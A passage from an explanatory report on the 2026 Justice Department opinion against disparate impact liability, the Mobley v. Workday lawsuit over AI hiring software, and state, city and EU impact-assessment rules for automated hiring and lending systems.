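The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law. On June 9, 2026, it told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. A Justice Department statement links the opinion to President Trump's 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability.

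The office starts from the principle that the US Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government but not equal results. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who can be liable for unequal results will be tempted to adjust them by race. In the office's view, a government that puts employers under this pressure is discriminating indirectly. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about New Haven's decision to discard a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others.

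The office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It would change each of the three steps.

| Step | Established approach | Justice Department's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes it | The applicant must also set out facts pointing to that cause when the case begins |
| Business justification | The employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity, often with a study of whether the test predicts performance | The practice only has to be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and common requirements count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
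| Alternative | The applicant identifies an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity | The alternative must be just as good in cost as well as results, and reasonable doubt favours the employer |

The last row could decide many disputes over models. Suppose the lender's alternative hiring model picks equally good recruits and raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85, but costs $5,000 a year more to run. On the Justice Department's reading, the lender could reject it because of the extra cost alone.

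The office lists aptitude tests, background checks and school-leaving requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related. The list does not mention résumé-screening software, but a company could argue that the software measures similar things. If courts accepted that argument, employers would have less reason to carry out the validity test described earlier.

Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination and that the Supreme Court has applied both of the statute's main prohibitions for decades without finding a constitutional conflict. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that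 disparate impact law pushes employers into decisions based on race. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check their AI systems.

The critics have the stronger case under current law. Duke Power lost in *Griggs* despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate, and the three steps that Congress adopted in 1991 do not mention intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office may be right about the company's intent, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on hidden intent.

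The government has better grounds for expecting the law to change. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in 2026, the Supreme Court interpreted a voting law about discriminatory results as applying only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former EEOC leaders answer that the case concerned drawing electoral districts by race, which is very different from hiring. Neither side can be sure how the Court would treat Title VII.

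### Can a company still choose the fairer model?

The opinion creates a problem for any company that searches for a less discriminatory model. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, so a rejected applicant from group A might argue that the lender chose the alternative model because of race.

The argument seems weaker when an employer chooses between two models before anyone applies, because that looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. New Haven threw away test results after particular people had earned promotions. The Supreme Court's majority in the same case accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The Court has not ruled on a case about machine learning.

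Correcting false records, replacing a poor label and testing whether a model recognises relevant qualifications are legally safer steps, because they improve accuracy for everyone and a company can justify them without referring to race. Picking the model with the smallest racial gap from a thousand candidates is harder to defend if the company cannot show that the model performs as well as the others. In hiring, Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex, so lowering the cut-off for one group is plainly unlawful.

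### The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and explain how an employer can show that a test with adverse impact is valid. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that they require too much. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance, and 19 for one that compares the content of a test with the content of the job.

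The EEOC plans to withdraw its interpretation of the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule for November 2026, effective in January 2027. The agency then sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the guidelines probably remain in force. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that can be analyzed by race and sex, but it must go through public comment first.

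The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations, but it still requires selection methods to be job-related and professionally developed. The rule took effect on July 31, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports, and has limited practical effect on private employers.

Disparate impact law would still apply if the guidelines were withdrawn. An applicant could bring a claim under Title VII, and the employer would still have to justify its practice, but it would lose an officially approved way of doing so. According to the National Law Review article, courts might keep using the guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of research and earlier rulings. An employer that deleted its validation studies now could lose its best evidence for defending a later claim.

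The article also advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests, so that the results stay confidential in a lawsuit. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued. Fear of liability gives such a company a reason to test for bias, but it also gives it a reason to withhold the results, and that conflicts with the idea of an impact assessment that outsiders can read.

The opinion does not address age discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims based on age in 2005, under a separate law. Employers can defend against these claims more easily, because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Even so, an employer whose language model calls back fewer older applicants, as in the tests by Bone and colleagues, should not assume that the opinion protects it.

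### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most direct test of these laws on hiring software so far. Workday sells personnel software that many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

The first important question in the lawsuit was whether a vendor can be liable when employers make the final choice. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, finding their claims similar enough to handle together for now. She did not decide whether the software had treated any of them unfairly.

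Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 covered recent additions to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes three main results:

- The plaintiffs may pursue a claim that the software screens out people through "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. The claim relies on the Americans with Disabilities Act.
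- They may also rely on California's discrimination law for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.
- Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The plaintiffs still have to show that the software responds to employment gaps and that this unfairly excludes disabled applicants. Testing it with pairs of résumés that differ only by a missing year, like the test suggested earlier for the invented lender, could help show whether it responds to gaps. Showing unfair exclusion would require information about the applicants.

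Workday denies the claims and says that its technology considers only job qualifications, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. The first point is a weak answer to a claim about proxies, because software can disadvantage disabled people without receiving information about disability. The testing could be a strong answer if the results support it.

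The disability claim rests on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which has its own ban on selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the employer can justify the criteria. The claim therefore does not depend on the argument over Title VII. If the ruling on California law survives an appeal, applicants in states with weaker laws may be able to use California's against the many software vendors headquartered there.

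### Colorado, California and New York City

In the United States, Colorado came closest to broadly requiring companies to forecast the effects of their AI systems. A law it passed in 2024 would have required companies using AI for important decisions about jobs, loans or insurance to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. Legislators first postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, then repealed the requirement through SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. No company ever had to comply, so there is no evidence from Colorado on whether compulsory assessments reduce bias.

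California kept a duty of this kind in its privacy law. Since January 1, 2026, larger businesses have had to complete a risk assessment before they start using personal information in ways that pose a significant risk. One such use is letting software replace or largely replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or healthcare. The assessment must cover the purpose, benefits, safeguards and possible harms to people, including discrimination. Businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess systems they were using before 2026, and must send summary information to the state privacy agency by April 1, 2028. Until then, there will be little evidence of how many comply.

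California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which probably includes most of what people put on a loan application. The duty would therefore apply more clearly to the invented lender's hiring model than to its loan model. The rules on automated decisions also do not apply if a person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation would not meet that standard, but an outsider would have trouble detecting this from the company's written procedures.

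California also makes employers liable for effects. Regulations in force since October 1, 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, and require employers to keep related records for four years. In a dispute, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the test was, and how the employer responded to the results. Companies therefore have a reason to forecast effects, although the regulations don't require it.

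New York City's Local Law 144 allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the adverse impact ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require a forecast of the tool's effects or set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.5. Other discrimination laws still apply.

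The audit also does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks better candidates. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 150 people among 10,000 applicants. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools several companies' data. Pooling can hide a disparity at one company, just as pymetrics' overall ratio hid adverse impact in some positions.

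Evidence on compliance is discouraging. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool that it covers. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with a bad ratio therefore has an incentive to decide that the law does not apply.

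The city has done little to check those judgements. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation. If the city detected the violations, an employer that used a tool for thirty days without an audit could be fined up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000, which could be a lot for a small firm.

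### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These rights include non-discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy.

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare or social housing. Among other private companies, it applies only to those that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. If the invented lender operated in the EU, it would need an assessment for its loan model but not for its hiring model. An ordinary employer using a high-risk hiring system would still have other duties, including having people oversee the system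 and telling applicants about it.

An assessment under Article 27 must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system, and for what purpose
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- which specific harms those people may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

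The last item improves on the voluntary templates described earlier, which have no field for appeals. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to list benefits, measure differences between groups or set a limit on acceptable harm. The lender could report that good payers in group B may lose loans, describe its complaints procedure and still use the model. It would have to send the results to a national authority but would not have to publish them. It could also reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, or rely on one by the system's supplier, as long as it kept the information up to date.

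These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act largely exempts private companies' systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that releases a model in mid-2027 might therefore never have to assess it under Article 27.

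In the meantime, lenders and employers in the EU must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires an assessment before a company uses automated profiling for decisions that seriously affect people, and it restricts decisions made solely by software. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A loan officer's signature may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction.

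EU law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the company has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. For jobs, this rule covers race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. For services such as loans, EU-wide rules cover only race and sex, and protection on other grounds depends on national law. The postponement of Article 27 doesn't change these rules, so a lender that waits until December 2027 to look for unequal effects may be liable for them before then.
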